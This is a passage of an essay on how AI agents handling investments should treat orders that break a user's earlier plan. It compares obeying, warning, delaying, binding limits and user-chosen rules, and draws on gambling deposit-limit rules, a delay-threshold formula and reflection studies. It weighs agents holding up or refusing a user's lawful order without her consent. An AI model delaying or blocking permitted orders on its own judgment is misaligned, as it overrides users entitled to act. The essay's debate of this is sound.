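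These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI has since updated the document, including in August 2026, but the change summaries in its *Model Release Notes* do not mention the guidance on long-term goals. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the document is a target that is usually up to three months ahead of how the models behave. In OpenAI's tests on examples from across the document, GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. These overall scores do not show how often either model reminds users of their earlier plans.

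Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document it calls a constitution, and warns that their outputs may not always follow it. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Users' reliance on Claude is acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection. When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally err on the side of their autonomy.

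The phrase about endorsement on reflection concerns how much people depend on Claude, not which orders Claude should refuse, though it sounds like an appeal to idealized preferences. The preference for autonomy seems more relevant to the investor's order, and would probably lead Claude to voice its concern and then help her. Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app mostly list harmful content that the app should avoid, so they offer less guidance on users who change their minds.

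### Five ways to handle a changed order

A developer could choose among at least five rules for an order that conflicts with an earlier plan:

| Rule | The investor wants to double her stake | The saver wants to sell everything |
|---|---|---|
| Obey at once | The agent doubles it | The agent sells |
| State the conflict, then obey | It mentions her limit, and doubles the stake if she repeats the order | It mentions his plan, and sells if he repeats the order |
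| Delay | It waits a day and asks again | It waits a day and asks again |
| Keep a binding limit | It refuses, if she made the limit binding | It refuses, if he made the plan binding |
| Ask beforehand which rule to use | It applies the rule she chose on Sunday | It applies the rule he chose when he made the plan |

Obeying at once works well when an order is small or easy to reverse. But it doesn't catch a user's slips or forgotten plans, and an order to double a stake is large and hard to reverse once the price has moved.

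An agent that states the conflict before acting can catch both, with a delay of a few seconds. This is close to what OpenAI asks for. A reminder probably won't stop many people from chasing their losses, since many of Heimer and colleagues' participants went past limits they were free to ignore. People may also stop reading the reminders. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions can teach them to confirm everything automatically, so an agent should save reminders for orders that matter.

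A delay gives strong feelings time to fade and still lets the user make the final decision. But waiting also affects the user's risk, because the money stays where it is. While the agent waits, the investor has $9,100 at risk instead of $18,200, but the saver has his whole account in a falling market. The developer must also decide what happens if the user doesn't answer when the agent asks again. If the saver misses that message, an agent that treats silence as consent will sell his shares, while one that treats it as a change of mind will leave him invested. And if the user never agreed to the delay, it is briefly paternalistic by Dworkin's definition.

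Refusing to loosen a binding limit avoids that objection, because the user asked for the restriction. But the investor never made her limit binding, so the agent needs another rule for her. A binding limit also restricts only one agent, and a user can open an account elsewhere. GAMSTOP partly solves this problem for British gamblers. People who sign up are blocked from all licensed gambling websites in Great Britain for six months, one year or five years, as they choose, and cannot cancel early. A similar scheme would not make sense for shares, since most people need to be able to sell them.

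The remaining option is to ask the user in advance. On Sunday, the agent could ask the investor whether to carry out the order, remind her first or wait a day if she tries to drop the limit while losing money. It should ask separately about selling in a crash, because someone who wants protection from her own boldness may not want it from her own fear. This lets people have different rules depending on how cautious and how trusting they are.

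It also raises the original problem again for the user's choice of rule. If the investor chose a one-day delay on Sunday and wants to abolish it on Thursday, the agent has to know whether Sunday's choice was binding. It could settle this by asking her on Sunday how long the choice should last. People may also choose badly because they cannot imagine how they will feel, so the agent should ask again after the first real test, once the user is calm. The developer has to pick a default for users who never answer.

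### Deposit limits and the frightened seller

Gambling companies in Great Britain already follow a rule that treats bold and cautious changes differently. Their online customers can limit how much they pay into their accounts over a day, a week or a month. Under the technical standards of the Gambling Commission, the British regulator, companies must apply a lower limit immediately. If a customer asks to raise his limit, the company must wait 24 hours and then ask him to confirm that he still wants the increase. If he doesn't answer, the old limit stays. Since 31 October 2025, companies have also had to prompt new customers to set a limit before their first deposit.

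The rule falls between a soft and a hard commitment. A customer can always lift his limit, but a delay prevents him from doing so on the night he is losing. He knows about the delay beforehand, so he is unlikely to see it as paternalistic interference.

There is less evidence that such limits reduce losses than their popularity with regulators might suggest. In *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) randomly assigned whether new customers of a gambling website were prompted to set a limit. Among 4,328 Finnish customers who mostly played slot machines, the prompted groups lost about as much over the next 90 days as the others. Customers could choose any limit, including one far above what they would ever spend. The trial did not test the waiting period, so it doesn't show whether a 24-hour delay helps people who have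 set a limit low enough to restrict their spending.

The argument for the asymmetry is that most gambling loses money on average. If the company delays a bet that the customer really wanted to place, he misses some fun but usually ends up richer. Delaying a move to a safer position could do him much more harm, so the rule lets him make it immediately.

Shares are different because they have usually gained value over long periods, so reducing risk can lose money. Suppose the saver has $100,000 in shares and his agent copies the gambling rule, acting at once on requests that lower his risk and waiting 24 hours on requests that raise it. He panics and abandons his plan to hold the shares, and the agent sells them all immediately. The next morning he regrets it and asks to buy them back, but the market rises 4 per cent during the 24-hour wait. He now has $4,000 less than if he had never sold.

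An agent could instead delay any departure from the plan, whether it raises or lowers risk, and carry out returns to the plan at once. The investor would have to wait to double her stake but could cut it back immediately, while the saver would have to wait to sell but could buy back immediately. This rule treats boldness and fear alike, and fits the reason for having a delay better than a rule that always favours caution.

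It depends on the saver having a plan worth protecting, though. If he "planned" to hold shares only by leaving a preselected box ticked, making him wait gives that box far too much weight. Delaying a sale can also seriously harm him if he has just lost his job and needs the money for rent. The agent could reduce that danger by immediately selling enough to cover, say, a year's bills and delaying only the rest. It could also cancel the delay if something happens that he listed in advance as a reason to reconsider his plan.

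### When a delay is worth its cost

OpenAI tells assistants to weigh the cost of acting on a wrong assumption against the cost of asking or waiting. As an illustration, let q be the chance that the user will later stand by her instruction, H the harm of obeying when she won't, and D the cost of delaying when she will. An agent that obeys causes an average harm of (1 − q)H, and one that delays causes an average harm of qD. It should therefore delay when

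(1 − q)H > qD

which is the same as

q < H / (H + D)

Suppose H is $2,000, roughly what the investor would lose on her extra shares if the price fell by 22 per cent, and D is $200, roughly the gain she would miss if the price rose by a little over 2 per cent while the agent waited. The threshold is then 2,000/2,200, or about 0.91, so the agent should delay unless it is at least 91 per cent sure that she will stand by her order. It will seldom be that sure about anyone, so with these figures it would delay nearly every order of this kind.

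That conclusion depends on treating interference as free. Call the cost of interfering with her decision I. A defender of momentary preferences might say that the agent wrongs her every time it holds up her order, even if she thanks it later. In that case, the agent should delay only when

(1 − q)H > qD + I

Someone who gives more weight to her later verdict might count the interference as a wrong only if she stands by the order, which adds I to D instead. The two views give these thresholds:

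| Cost of interference | If it counts every time | If it counts only when she stands by her order |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| $300 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| $1,000 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| $2,000 | Never delay | 0.48 |

No market price gives the value of I. Two developers who agree about the investor's psychology and finances can still disagree about whether to delay her order, because one objects more strongly to interfering with her.

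The formula also overstates the benefit of delays, because it assumes that waiting always prevents the harm. Some people who will later regret an order will repeat it the next day. If only one in five of the people who would regret the order change their minds during the delay, the harm it prevents falls from $2,000 to $400 on average. Even if interference costs nothing, the threshold then drops from 0.91 to 400/600, or about 0.67. It drops further if the wait also costs something to the people who repeat the order and regret it.

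For the saver, the answer depends on how fast the market is moving. Suppose selling by mistake would make him miss a 10 per cent recovery on his $100,000, so H is $10,000. If a day's wait would cost him 1 per cent when he is right to sell, D is $1,000 and the threshold is again 0.91. If it would cost him 5 per cent, D is $5,000 and the threshold falls to 0.67. An agent should therefore be more willing to obey him when prices are falling fast, although he is also more likely to be panicking then, which lowers q. But neither he nor the agent can tell which way prices will go next. If a rise is as likely as a fall of the same size, a day's wait costs him nothing on average, and the delay mainly imposes another day of the risk and fear he asked to avoid.

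Outcome bias can also distort q. Suppose the investor will regret doubling her stake whenever the shares later fall, and a fall is as likely as a rise. Then q is only about 0.5, and the agent would delay the order even if she had calmly planned it for months. The formula should therefore define q as the chance that she stands by the order before she knows the result.

The formula multiplies each cost by its probability, which makes the agent risk-neutral about its own mistakes. At a q of 0.95, the agent should obey the investor, since obeying does $100 of harm on average and delaying costs $190 on average. But one such order in 20 would cost her $2,000. A user who would rather accept many small delays than risk an occasional large loss has a good reason to want the delay anyway, which is another argument for asking users which rule they prefer.

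### Assistants that prompt reflection

A delay is more likely to help if the user thinks the decision over in the meantime, and an assistant can encourage that without recommending an answer. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*. They asked 21 people to invest on a simulated trading platform for a cautious 40-year-old with a horizon of about ten years. Participants used one assistant that recommended funds and another that asked them to write down what they would change in the portfolio and why, then inserted its feedback into their text.

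Writing out their reasons fitted participants' thinking better and led to slightly better outcomes, but the recommendations gave them more new ideas and took less mental effort. Participants split evenly over which assistant they preferred, so an agent that insists on written reasons would annoy many users. The study was small, and everyone invested for the same imaginary client, so it does not show whether writing out reasons helps people settle their own attitude to risk or cope with their own losses.

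Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecti-Mate*, recruited 128 people who were facing a big life decision. Each person first wrote about the decision alone, then discussed it for at least ten turns with one of two agents built on the same language model. One agent kept track of whether the person had mentioned feelings and values, outside circumstances and past experience. It then asked about whatever the person had left out, or drew out a thought they had barely developed. The other agent had the same general aims but kept no such record.

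People who talked to the agent with the record used language that combined more kinds of thinking, and they rated its support more highly. People who talked to the other agent all used much the same analytical language. Nobody had to decide anything during the study, so it can't show that the conversations led to better choices. But the results suggest a problem with an agent that asks the saver only for reasons and figures. He may find it easier to defend his old plan than to explain his fear, even if the fear has taught him how much loss he can live with. The agent could also ask him how he would feel during another month like this one, and how he would feel if he sold and prices recovered.

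Ten turns of conversation are reasonable for someone deciding whether to change careers, but they are a lot to ask of a man watching his savings fall. The saver's agent could have most of that conversation with him when he first makes his plan and chooses what the agent should do if he panics. During the crash, it could remind him of his answers and ask what has changed.
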